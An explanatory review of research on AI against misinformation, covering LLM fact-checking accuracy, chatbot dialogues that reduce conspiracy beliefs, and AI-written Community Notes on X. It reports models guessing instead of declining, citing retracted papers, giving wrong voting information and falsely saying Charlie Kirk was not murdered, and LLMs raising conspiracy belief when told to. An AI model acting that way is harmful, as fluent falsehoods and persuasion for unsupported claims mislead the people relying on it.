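# AI as a defense against misinformation: debunking dialogues, fact-checking and AI-written Community Notes

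## How accurately can AI check a claim, and do its verdicts help readers?

Misinformation means false or misleading claims, whether or not the person spreading them intends to deceive. The established remedy is the fact-check, in which a journalist gathers evidence on a circulating claim and publishes a verdict with the reasons. Experiments in several countries have found that such corrections can reduce belief in false claims, according to a review of the research in Wack and Warren (2026), *Fact-check?*. But each check takes skilled people time, and they cannot keep up. PolitiFact, a leading American fact-checking organization, covered 25,224 claims between its launch in 2007 and October 2024, or about four a day, according to DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. On the social network X, users asked two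 chatbots for more than 1.5 million fact-checks in eight months of 2025, according to Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), *@Grok Is This True?*.

Those chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text that answer in ordinary language. LLMs make convincing falsehoods easier to produce, but people also use them against misinformation, chiefly in three ways. In AI fact-checking, an LLM gives a verdict on a claim. In a debunking dialogue, a chatbot argues against a conspiracy theory (a claim, contrary to the publicly accepted account, that people secretly plotted to cause an event) with evidence tailored to the user's own reasons for believing it. Automated accounts on X propose Community Notes, short sourced notes that add context to posts and that human users rate. Debunking dialogues and AI-written notes both depend on accurate fact-checking, since an argument or note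 based on a wrong verdict adds another error.

### The steps of an automated fact-check

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) write in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* that a full fact-checking system has to detect a claim, retrieve evidence, judge the claim and justify the judgment. For example, given the invented post "Violent crime here has doubled since the new mayor took office. Disgraceful," the system has to drop the opinion and keep the claim about crime, find police figures for the right city and years, compare them, and write a short answer that links to them. A chatbot does all this in seconds, but it can make a mistake at any step.

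Identifying the claim to check is harder on social media than in a test set, because much of what people post is not a sincere question about a fact. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 requests to Grok, the chatbot built into X, from January and February 2026. They used another LLM to sort the requests, and it classed 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Some users, for example, tag Grok only to mock the post's author.

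Retrieval fails most plainly when no reliable account exists yet, as in the first hours after an attack or a disaster, when rumors and fake footage are already circulating. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes users turning to Grok as AI-generated videos of strikes that never happened spread alongside recycled pictures from other wars. According to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), the volume and reach of manipulated content were far greater in the 2026 Middle East conflict than before. Images and videos are also hard to check because a text search rarely settles whether they are genuine or where they came from. However, only 5% of the answered requests in Wack and Warren's data concerned the authenticity of an image or video, while about 90% concerned the truth of a stated fact.

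An AI system can also retrieve a bad source and present it as reliable. McIntosh and Agrawal (2026), in *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax*, asked ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. It recommended a peer-reviewed paper without mentioning that the journal had retracted it in 2017. For a question about immunology, it offered a paper retracted in 2024 for falsified data as the single authoritative citation. Critics picked these two examples, which show that the failure happens but not how often.

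An LLM judging a claim can guess, giving a fluent verdict without grounds for one, and models differ greatly in how often they decline instead. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer rather than a partial answer or none. For the version of the test launched in October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon lowest at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%.

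These hallucination rates are shares of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, not of all questions. A hypothetical model that answered 65% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 59% would give a wrong answer to about 21 questions in 100 and a partial answer or none to about 14. GPT-6.2 Astra also ranked second among all models for the share of questions it answered correctly. The test measures recall, so a fact-checker with a search tool should face fewer questions it can't answer. The tendency to guess matters most when a search finds nothing, as happens with breaking news.

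The written explanations that are meant to let readers catch these errors often lack the evidence needed to do so. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest gave a verdict with no evidence.

### How often the verdicts are right

In the broadest test against professional verdicts, DeVerna and colleagues (2025) ran 15 LLMs on more than 6,000 PolitiFact claims. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six labels, which run from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or respond that they lacked the information. For each label, an F1 score combines how often the model is right when it uses the label with the share of claims deserving the label that receive it. The study reports macro F1, the average of these scores over the six labels, where 1 is perfect.

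Without any outside information, standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Versions built to reason at length before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search helped some models, adding 0.50 to GPT-4o's score and 0.35 to its smaller version's, but Google's Gemini models scored lower with search and almost never cited a page. Models scored highest when the researchers gave them summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, using an automatic search to find the summaries most similar to the claim. With those summaries, GPT-4o reached 0.90.

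DeVerna and colleagues conclude that lack of access to the right information limits these systems more than weak reasoning does. That seems correct as far as it goes, but the models scored 0.90 mostly by matching claims to existing checks and copying the results. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the summary for the claim being tested was among the top six in 98% of cases. The GPT models with search had a similar advantage, since 44% to 59% of their answers linked directly to the PolitiFact article. Looking up old checks is useful because old falsehoods come back, but it is weak evidence of how well a model would judge a claim that no human has checked yet. The researchers did not test breaking news, and their models are well behind those of late 2026.

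Sorting claims into PolitiFact's six labels is a harder task than most readers would need AI to do. In earlier work that DeVerna and colleagues cite, GPT-3 matched PolitiFact nearly 70% of the time when the researchers reduced the scale to true or false. On the full scale, its accuracy ranged from 10% to 47%, depending on the label.

Users' requests to Grok on X test AI fact-checking on claims that people actually wonder about. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, reported that "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to the chatbot in the six months after X integrated it. In the February 2026 version of their paper, Renault and colleagues compared AI verdicts on 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok's replies on X agreed with the humans 54.5% of the time, and replies from Perplexity, an AI search engine with its own bot on X, agreed 57.7% of the time. The humans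 agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time. In later figures reported by Wack and Warren, covering 188 posts and three hired fact-checkers, Grok agreed with the humans almost as often as they agreed with one another (57.9% against 59.3%).

On posts like these, professional fact-checkers disagree with each other about as often as they disagree with Grok, so their disagreements with Grok don't show that it errs on four posts in ten. Grok is comparable, on average, to one more fact-checker, and no single verdict, human or automated, deserves much confidence. The two bots gave opposite verdicts, one true and the other false, on 13.6% of the posts that both had rated. Indicator similarly says that Grok's assessments may be more right than wrong at scale, but strongly advises against relying on a single one for fast-moving news or images of conflict.

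In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026) posed as a "casually curious" user and asked seven chatbots scripted questions about conspiracy theories. Some questions were neutral ("Who killed JFK?"), while others assumed the theory was true ("Why did the CIA kill JFK?"). The topics included five long-debunked theories and four that were circulating at the time, such as the claim that Democrats had created Hurricane Milton. Responses varied markedly by chatbot and by theory. The chatbots pushed back most consistently on racist theories and on theories about national traumas such as the September 11 attacks, which suggests that companies had added protections topic by topic. The researchers collected their data in late 2024, and companies have since replaced the models several times.

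Recent models still make errors on documented facts. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had seven AI services tested on questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports that 13.9% of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and that 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Error rates varied more by service than by question. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, Microsoft's Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten.

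McQue (2026) covered the findings for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web version. Election offices publish the correct answers to most of these questions, so missing evidence cannot explain the errors. In a poll described by the newsletter Anchor Change, 43% of voters who had used AI for political information, or might do so, named fact-checking as a use.

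### Why the mix of claims matters

A platform can't predict from an accuracy figure alone what will happen if it lets an AI system label posts, because the result also depends on how many of the claims are false. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 claims, 50 are false, and a checker is right 90% of the time on both the false claims and the true ones.

| | Checker says "false" | Checker says "true" | Total |
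|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| True claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are false, and an AI checker correctly judges 90% of the false claims and 90% of the true ones. It flags 140 claims as false, but only 45 of them (32%) are. Its overall accuracy is 90%, lower than the 95% that a useless checker would score by calling every claim true. For 90% of its flags to be correct while it still caught 45 false claims, the checker could wrongly flag only 5 of the 950 true claims, so it would have to judge 99.5% of true claims correctly.

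If half of 1,000 claims were false, the same 90% checker would flag 450 false claims and 50 true ones, so 90% of its flags would be correct. Requests to Grok look much more like this second case. Wack and Warren found that Grok judged 51.4% of the 19,042 questioned posts with a clear verdict to be true. Those are Grok's own verdicts, but the researchers also ran a sample through Perplexity's model. Among the verdicts it could resolve, it agreed with 84.2% of the "true" ones and 79.8% of the "false" ones. A system that answers when someone has doubts therefore needs far less accuracy than one that scans every post on a platform and attaches labels.

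### Whether the verdicts help readers

An AI fact-check doesn't help readers who ignore it, even if it is correct, and it can do harm if it is wrong. The usual starting point is an experiment that DeVerna and colleagues published in PNAS in 2024. It used ChatGPT 3.5, so it is now mainly of historical interest as a test of AI, but its design is worth following.

The researchers showed 2,159 American participants 40 real political headlines. Half were true and half false, and equal numbers favored Democrats and Republicans. One group said whether they believed each headline, and the other said whether they would share it. Within each group, some participants saw no fact-check, some saw human fact-checks, some saw ChatGPT's verdict under every headline, and some could click to reveal it. The main measure was discernment, the percentage of true headlines a person believes (or would share) minus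 the percentage of false ones.

ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave no clear verdict on the other two. It did far worse on the true headlines, labeling 3 true and 4 false, with no clear verdict on 13. Participants who saw its verdicts under every headline scored 4.5 points lower on belief discernment than those who saw no checks, a difference that could easily be chance. Letting participants choose whether to see the verdicts made almost no difference compared with no checks, and neither version improved discernment in sharing. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points for belief and 9 for sharing.

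The averages obscure both harmful and helpful effects. When ChatGPT wrongly called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by about 13 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief in the headline rose by 9 points. Willingness to share true headlines rose by 11 points when ChatGPT had confirmed them. Participants who chose to look at the checks were more likely to believe false headlines, including ones ChatGPT had correctly labeled false, but they may have clicked on stories they were already inclined to believe.

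ChatGPT's fact-checks probably helped readers less than human ones largely because ChatGPT confirmed only 3 of the 20 true headlines. The human checks worked mostly by raising belief in true headlines, by nearly 16 points, and left belief in false ones largely unchanged. Participants also knew that the AI checks came from ChatGPT, while those who saw human checks were not told who had written them, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the verdicts' quality from readers' reactions to the label.

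Newer evidence is more favorable. In a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that LLM fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks did in other studies. *Asking Grok* (2026) cites a study from the same year by Chae and Tewksbury in which knowing that AI was involved did not necessarily make a fact-check less persuasive. Better verdicts are the most likely reason for the improvement since ChatGPT 3.5, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

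However, readers' responses to a fact-check can depend on which model is named as its source. When Renault and colleagues told participants which model had produced a check, responses split along party lines for Grok but not for Perplexity. The choice of model also differs by party on X, where people who request fact-checks from Grok are much more likely to be Republicans and those who ask Perplexity are more likely to be Democrats.

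## Do conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories?

A debunking dialogue responds to one believer's own reasons, unlike a fact-check under a headline, which gives every reader the same verdict. Many psychologists expected arguing with believers to achieve little, because they thought conspiracy theories met needs, such as a sense of control, that facts don't address. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) proposed a simpler explanation for past failures: believers often know a great deal about their theory and rely on different evidence from one another, so a general rebuttal misses the points that matter to them. Earlier experiments had mostly used fixed texts, as Dollman (2025) notes in *Debunkbot Analysis*. An LLM can draw on information about almost any theory and tailor its reply to the person.

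### The 2024 study and its correction

The researchers recruited American adults online for the study's two main experiments. Participants first described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, restated the theory in one sentence, and participants rated that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). This theory is called the participant's focal belief. The researchers excluded people who did not describe an actual conspiracy theory, rated theirs below 50 or said the summary was inaccurate.

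The researchers then randomly assigned 60% of participants to discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo. They gave the model each person's reasons and rating and told it to persuade the person that the theory was unsupported. The other 40% talked with the model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats or dogs are better. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. The conversations lasted three rounds and 8.4 minutes on average, and afterwards participants rated the same sentence again.

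In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more on the 0 to 100 scale among people who discussed their theory than in the control group. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. As a share of the starting rating, belief fell by 21% and 19%, hence the widely reported figure of "about 20%". That figure is the average loss of confidence, not the share of believers who gave up the theory. In the first experiment, 27.4% of those who discussed their theory ended below 50, against 2.4% of the control group.

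These figures come from the original article, which contains errors. In 2026 the journal *Science* issued an expression of concern, which Phelan summarizes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The article's screening rules did not match those in the published analysis, and a code-merging error had added extraneous rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 the researchers added corrected data to their public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). The corrected samples are 748 and 1,346 people, down from 774 and 1,553 in the article. The primary analyses cover the 2,044 people who gave ratings both before and after the conversation.

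The archive's updated abstract still reports that belief fell by about 20%, that the drop persisted for two months, and that belief in other conspiracy theories fell too. The researchers told *Science* that the corrected results match the original ones in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. *Science* was still evaluating the new analysis when it issued the notice and appears not to have published a final correction by early December 2026, so the figures in the 2024 article may change a little.

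The main result will probably stand. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan says he and his students reproduced the result in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. Several later experiments, described below, also found the effect in new samples.

The researchers surveyed participants in the first experiment again after 10 days and after two months. Belief in the focal theory had not changed significantly from its level just after the conversation, although about a third of participants did not answer the second follow-up survey. The conversations also weakened belief in theories that participants had not discussed. Average belief in the other popular theories that a participant had believed at the start fell by 9.4 points, compared with 3.3 in the control group. A difference of about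 5 points remained two months later.

The researchers hired a professional fact-checker to examine 128 of the model's claims, taken from sample conversations on 11 kinds of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 of them true and one misleading. LLMs do much worse when they judge other people's claims. The model probably did better here because it could choose what to say and most of the theories were old and heavily documented. Checking claims one by one can't show whether the model left out inconvenient facts.

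About 1.2% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control program. The conversations did not significantly reduce their belief in it, which is reassuring, but the group was so small that the margin of error ran from a 39-point fall to a 52-point rise.

### Why the conversations work

The evidence, the polite back-and-forth, the length of the replies or the AI's apparent neutrality could have made the original conversations persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature at a time to separate their effects. They ran two experiments with a total of 2,193 Americans, using GPT-4 in the first and GPT-5.2 in the second.

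| Experiment | Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard debunking dialogue | 10.9 |
| 1 | AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| 1 | AI told to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| 1 | Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| 1 | Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| 1 | Belief rated before participants explained their evidence | 10.3 |
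| 1 | Participants' own evidence left out of the rated sentence | 13.3 |
| 1 | AI told to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |
| 2 | Standard debunking dialogue | 14.6 |
| 2 | One tailored message, no dialogue | 11.8 |
| 2 | Dialogue on an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, only the version without facts and arguments differed detectably from the standard dialogue. But the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the standard dialogue's effect, so it could have missed 2 or 3 points added by a friendly tone or apparent neutrality. Still, given the data, each of the other versions has at least a 97% probability of keeping at least half of the standard effect.

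When the researchers barred the model from using facts, its messages still described the participants' theories as false, but used analogies, stories and emotional appeals. It included a request to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks, in 91% of its first messages. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. The instruction to be brief halved the number of words but cut the number of claims by only a third, because the model mostly cut its attempts to build rapport.

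Belief also fell further in conversations where the model relied more on evidence and cited more sources, but not in those where it relied more on rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy. This comparison is weaker evidence because another LLM rated the strategies and the researchers did not assign them at random. The instruction to avoid facts also removed citations, precision and logical argument, so the experiment can't show which of these matters most.

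In the second experiment, a single tailored message produced an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. The back-and-forth may therefore add something, but most of the effect occurs without it. A single tailored message is close to an ordinary AI fact-check, except that it addresses the reader's own reasons for believing the claim.

The conversations also work when participants don't see the source as an impartial machine. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 955 people and found the conversations about as effective when participants thought they were talking to a human expert rather than an AI.

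A Dutch and German team with no members from the original group found that chatbots can be less persuasive when people know they are talking to an AI. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) tested conversations about COVID-19 conspiracy theories. Belief fell by 7.9 points relative to the control group when participants knew they were talking to an AI, and by 13.8 when they believed it was a person. The researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which may have removed some of the most suspicious participants, though the two groups had similar starting beliefs. A public service that labels its chatbot as AI might therefore reduce belief in health conspiracy theories less than an experiment that presents the AI as a person would suggest.

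However, evidence can persuade people even when it is unsound. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that LLMs could also raise belief in conspiracy theories when instructed to argue for them.

### Theories that are still forming

If debunking works mainly by presenting facts, it should be harder just after a shocking event, when few facts are known. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested this after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Both experiments began within a week of the event, and they included 472 and 1,042 people, respectively, who held conspiratorial views about it. Half were assigned to talk with a Google Gemini model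 that argued against their theory, a quarter to discuss cats and dogs with it, and the rest to read a fact-checked list of 15 points about the event.

Compared with the chat about pets, the debunking dialogue reduced belief by 7.0 points after the assassination attempt on Trump and by 7.5 points after Kirk's death. Compared with the list of facts, the differences were 5.6 and 6.5 points, so the conversation reduced belief more than a list of the same kind of information. These effects are about half the 13-point difference from the control group in the second *Just the Facts* experiment, where participants could name any theory.

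In the Trump experiment, 32 people quit during or after the debunking dialogue, compared with 3 in the chat about pets and none among those who read the list of facts. The researchers still found the effect when they counted everyone who quit as having kept the same level of belief. But under the most pessimistic assumptions about those who quit, they could not be confident that the dialogue worked better than the list. In the Kirk experiment, where a smaller share of participants quit, the dialogue's advantage over the list held even under those assumptions.

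The Gemini model's approach varied with how much was known. Almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, and the model relied less on facts than in conversations about older theories. Its replies more often included cautions, open questions and recommendations of credible sources. After Kirk's killing, when more was known, its approach was much closer to the one it used for older theories. But in 34 conversations its replies included the false claim that Kirk had not been murdered, a serious mistake of the kind that AI fact-checkers make on breaking news. In the first days after an event, a suspicion of a plot may also turn out to be right, and a chatbot instructed to argue against it could mislead people.

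Evidence that the conversations protect people against later theories is mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, another gunman hid on Trump's property and was later charged with attempted assassination. Participants who had the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of believing that the truth about this incident would stay hidden from most people. The preregistered Kirk follow-up found no such effect on beliefs about an attack on a Michigan church. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower, but once the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up, the difference was 2.3 points and no longer statistically significant.

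### Who changes their mind

Average belief fell in nearly every group of believers examined, including people with the most extreme starting ratings. The size of the effect may depend on how important the theory is to the person. In the 2024 study, the effect was smaller for theories that were more important to a participant's worldview, and it was only 5.8 points among those who gave the highest importance rating. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, the effect was 9.8 points for people who rated their theory very important and 14.7 for the rest, but that difference could be due to chance.

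Across three experiments, the conversations reduced belief more among people who trusted AI more. Each step up a seven-point trust scale added about 2 points to the reduction, although belief still fell by nearly 11 points among people with fairly low trust. It fell less among participants who found the counterarguments they had already heard unconvincing. Having friends and relatives who shared the belief made no detectable difference, and neither did age, education or religiosity.

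In the 2024 study, belief also fell more among open-minded people, those who say that beliefs should change with the evidence. But participants answered the questions on open-mindedness about 12 days after the conversation, so changing their minds may have made some see themselves as more open-minded.

Conversations with AI can also weaken beliefs tied to political or ethnic loyalties. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) report two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. AI conversations reduced their confidence in those claims. The strongest deniers' confidence fell most, though it also had the furthest to fall. Tailoring the arguments to participants' values worked no better than tailoring the information, which fits the finding that facts matter most. In another preregistered experiment, with 1,224 Americans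 who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory, a conversation with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced belief substantially more than an unrelated chat or a bare statement that the theory was a dangerous conspiracy. Participants who had started with an unfavorable view of Jews also became more favorable.

### How much the change amounts to

Most believers still believe their theory after the conversation, though they are typically less sure of it. In the standard dialogues of *Just the Facts*, average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6 in the first experiment and from 80.5 to 65.9 in the second. Both final averages are closer to "probably true" (75) than to "uncertain" (50). Among people who started above 50, 16.5% ended below it in the first experiment and 23.1% in the second, compared with 1.5% of the second experiment's control group. *Just the Facts* argues that it is hard to reconcile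 nearly a quarter of believers dropping below 50 after a few minutes with the idea that evidence can't change their minds, which is a fair reading.

It is less clear whether weaker belief changes what people do. In the 2024 study, participants became more willing to ignore or unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory. Their intention to join a protest supporting it did not change significantly, but few had planned to join one to begin with. The researchers also tried to measure a real action by having GPT-4 Turbo write petitions against each theory for participants to sign. Reviewers judged that only about half of the petitions they checked opposed the theory. For example, the petition for one participant who thought the government was hiding aliens called for more transparency about aliens.

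All the American experiments relied on people who take online surveys, usually for pay. They did not choose to have their beliefs challenged. In *Just the Facts*, they signed up without knowing that the study concerned conspiracy theories, and few left when they found out. But 56% of them had a bachelor's degree, compared with 36% of American adults aged 25 and older, and the researchers did not specifically recruit people who are active in conspiracy groups. In 2024 Costello and colleagues thought it quite unlikely that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to such a chatbot, so even a persuasive one might not reach them.

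Participants might also report a change because they sense that the researchers want one. Costello, Rabb and colleagues reply that earlier research found little sign of this in anonymous online experiments, and that people would hardly remember the researchers' aim a month or two later. *Just the Facts* provides more direct evidence, finding that telling participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds did not increase the effect. The AI's purpose was also obvious in the version without facts, where it still called the theory false, but belief fell by only 3.8 points. A wish to please the researchers is therefore unlikely to explain most of the change.

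Another possibility is that people change their minds simply because they stop to think. Researchers have tested a chatbot based on "street epistemology", a method of asking people how they arrived at a belief instead of arguing against it. Believers who talked with it became less convinced of their theories, but so did believers who completed a reflection exercise without a chatbot. Reflection can evidently soften some beliefs, but it can't account for most of the effect of debunking dialogues. Control participants in those experiments also wrote out their theory and their evidence, and in *Just the Facts* their belief then fell by only 1.4 points. However, they didn't have to look for weaknesses in their reasons. Questions that invite doubt may still help when facts are scarce, as in the conversations after the attempt on Trump's life.

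## Do AI-written Community Notes work on X?

A Community Note appears under a misleading post for everyone who sees it, whereas a debunking dialogue reaches only people who talk to a chatbot. AI now writes more than half of the notes that X shows, and human raters like its notes at least as much as those written by people. Much less is known about whether the AI-written notes are accurate, because nearly all the evidence comes from ratings.

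### How X decides which notes to show

Volunteers called contributors write notes and rate each other's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone once its status is "Currently Rated Helpful" ("helpful status" for short). X assigns this status with a bridging algorithm, a scoring rule that favors notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other, so a simple majority of helpful ratings isn't enough.

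Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, describe the core of the algorithm as a formula that predicts each rating:

rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

A rating of helpful counts as 1, somewhat helpful as 0.5 and not helpful as 0. The algorithm estimates every number on the right-hand side from the ratings themselves. It uses no data on raters' politics, but their viewpoint numbers largely match the left-right divide. If one side likes a note and the other doesn't, the viewpoint term accounts for most of the difference and the note's helpfulness score stays low.

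Suppose the overall average is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient, and left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters +1. Two notes each receive 100 ratings of either "helpful" or "not helpful".

| | Helpful ratings from the left | Helpful ratings from the right | Share helpful | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90% | 0.2 |
| Note B | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 80% | 0.5 |

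Note A's ratings average 1 on the left and 0 on the right. A helpfulness score of 0.2 and a viewpoint of −0.5 fit both, since 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0. Note B averages 0.8 on both sides, so its viewpoint is 0 and its helpfulness score is 0.5. The publication threshold is 0.4, according to Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI*. X would therefore show Note B but not Note A, even though Note A has the larger share of helpful ratings.

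The real algorithm also pulls every note's score toward zero, and a note needs enough ratings to overcome that pull. In practice the minimum is about 10, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the team that runs Community Notes. Most notes never get a verdict and stay labeled "Needs More Ratings".

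A study cited by Miller and colleagues found that reposts of a misleading post fall by 46% after X attaches a note. But a late note misses the hours when a post spreads fastest. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond the Crowd* that notes on health posts took a median of 17.6 hours to receive a status.

### How AI writers joined

In July 2025, X announced a pilot that let outside developers run AI note writers, and it admitted the first one on September 2. By mid-November, an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle had published 1,143 notes and had written more than any other contributor since the start of September, according to *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* (Mantzarlis, 2025). In February 2026, X added Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and revises in response to human feedback. In the first three weeks of May, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible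 notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*.

New AI writers have to pass three automated checks on 50 test notes before human raters see their work. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a filter for harassment and abuse. For the third check, a model trained on past ratings estimates whether each note addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. Of the 65 accounts that began this process, 32 published notes for rating.

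X then limits how many notes each AI writer can submit, using its recent "hit rate":

hit rate = (helpful notes − not helpful notes) / all counted notes

The number of notes an AI writer can submit each day depends on its hit rate, which is the percentage of its notes rated helpful minus the percentage rated not helpful. Only notes with a verdict or at least 10 ratings count. A writer with 200 counted notes, of which 30 are helpful, 10 are not helpful and 160 are undecided, has a hit rate of 10% and can submit 50 notes a day. A hit rate of 15% allows 200 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. By the same count, 10.4% of human notes are rated helpful and 9.0% are rated not helpful, for a hit rate of 1.4%. An AI writer with that hit rate could submit only about five notes a day.

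AI writers also have to choose from lists of posts that users have questioned, either by requesting a note or by asking Grok whether the post is true. Writers with good records get access to longer lists, which include posts that fewer people have questioned. Posts reach the longer lists sooner, with a median age in June 2026 of about 3 hours for the longest list and about 10 hours for the shortest.

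### How AI notes compare with human notes

Early tests took place outside X. Zhou, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used expert evaluation and a user study in *Customized large language models can outperform Community Notes in correcting misinformation*. Supernotes used an LLM to combine several proposed notes into one. Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) report in *Fact-checking at a crossroads* that recruited participants in a small experiment rated the combined notes as more helpful than the best existing ones. But recruited participants are asked to read every note, whereas notes on X compete for volunteers' attention.

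In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran the first field test of an AI writer on X. From November 2025 to January 2026, their system used Grok to search for evidence and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and to write the note. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. The researchers compared these notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

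Individual raters preferred the AI notes. On average, 80% of the ratings an AI note received from left-leaning raters were "helpful", compared with 68% for a human note. Among right-leaning raters, the figures were 73% and 67%. The advantage was much smaller when the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. The two ratings were equal in 71% of these comparisons, while the AI note was rated higher in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%.

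Despite the better ratings, only 13.1% of the AI notes reached helpful status, compared with 18.0% of the human notes. Timing is a likely reason, because the AI writer could not see a post until enough users had flagged it. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI one. Earlier notes have more time to collect ratings, and the algorithm holds down the scores of notes with few ratings. The median AI note received 22 ratings, while the median human note received 51. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, the two kinds reached helpful status about equally often. The same was true of notes written within an hour of each other, although that comparison covers only 405 notes.

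*AI Writers on Community Notes*, a platform-wide comparison by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, seems to favor AI strongly. It covers 423,915 notes written between September 2025 and March 2026, including 31,464 by 24 AI accounts. AI notes reached helpful status about twice as often as human notes.

| Notes compared | AI notes with helpful status | Human notes with helpful status |
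|---|---|---|
| R Street: all notes on X | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Li and Bakker: all notes on the same posts | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Li and Bakker: at least 30 ratings | 27.9% | 27.0% |
| Li and Bakker: written within an hour of each other | 21.6% | 22.8% |

The two studies differ mainly in which human notes they include. R Street counts every human note. These include notes on obscure posts, which get few ratings, and notes arguing that a post is not misleading, which AI writers can't submit. Li and Bakker count only human notes on posts that users had flagged and their AI writer had selected. Human notes reached helpful status twice as often on those posts as on X overall, so the choice of posts probably explains much of the gap R Street found. R Street also covers many AI writers, some of which may be better than Li and Bakker's.

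Both studies found that raters reject AI notes less often. Among notes that received a verdict, R Street found that 88.8% of AI notes were rated helpful, compared with 68.5% of human notes. Li and Bakker's figures work out to 92% for AI notes and 81% for human notes. This is better evidence for AI notes than R Street's headline comparison because the advantage remains when both kinds of note are on the same posts.

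X's own AI writer, the Community Writer, now produces most AI notes. One model predicts which posts are likely to get a helpful note, and two versions of Grok research them and draft notes. Other models reject weak drafts. After submitting a note, the system checks the note's ratings every minute and deletes the note if it seems unlikely to succeed. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026 the Community Writer wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those shown, while using only 22% of contributors' ratings.

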